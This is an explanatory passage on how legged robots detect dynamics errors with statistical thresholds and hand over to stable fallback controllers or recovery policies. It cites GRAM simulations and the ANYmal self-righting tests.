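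A robot that checks 50 times a second makes 180,000 checks an hour, so it needs a strict threshold to avoid frequent false alarms. With a threshold of five standard errors, independent checks would raise about one false alarm every ten hours. An average error of 0.3 m/s² would take about 278 readings, or 5.6 seconds, to reach that threshold, and an error of 1 m/s² would take half a second. Such a check could detect a wrong payload during a walk, but might be too slow to prevent a sudden fall.

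After an alarm, the robot needs a controller that still works under unfamiliar physics. In the delay example, a controller with a fallback gain of 0.3 reduces the error slowly but remains stable for every b, even with a delay of two steps. With a gain of 0.8 and the same delay, the error would diverge at b = 1. But a low gain is not always safe. If the error grew by 10 percent per step without control, as it might for a balancing robot, the weakest motor would need a gain above 0.5 even without delay.

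The fallback must also cope with whatever posture the robot is in when the first controller hands over. In GRAM's simulated tests, switching between separately trained policies did no better than the adaptive policy alone under large changes. A single policy scored 0.46 when its adaptive and robust modes trained on separate episodes and 0.58 when they alternated within episodes. Alternating trains the robust mode to take over in the middle of a movement.

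A fallback policy can also help after the robot has fallen. Hwangbo and colleagues trained a separate policy to get ANYmal back on its feet and tested it on the real robot from nine starting positions, including one almost upside down. The robot righted itself every time, but the team activated the policy manually and did not test automatic switching.
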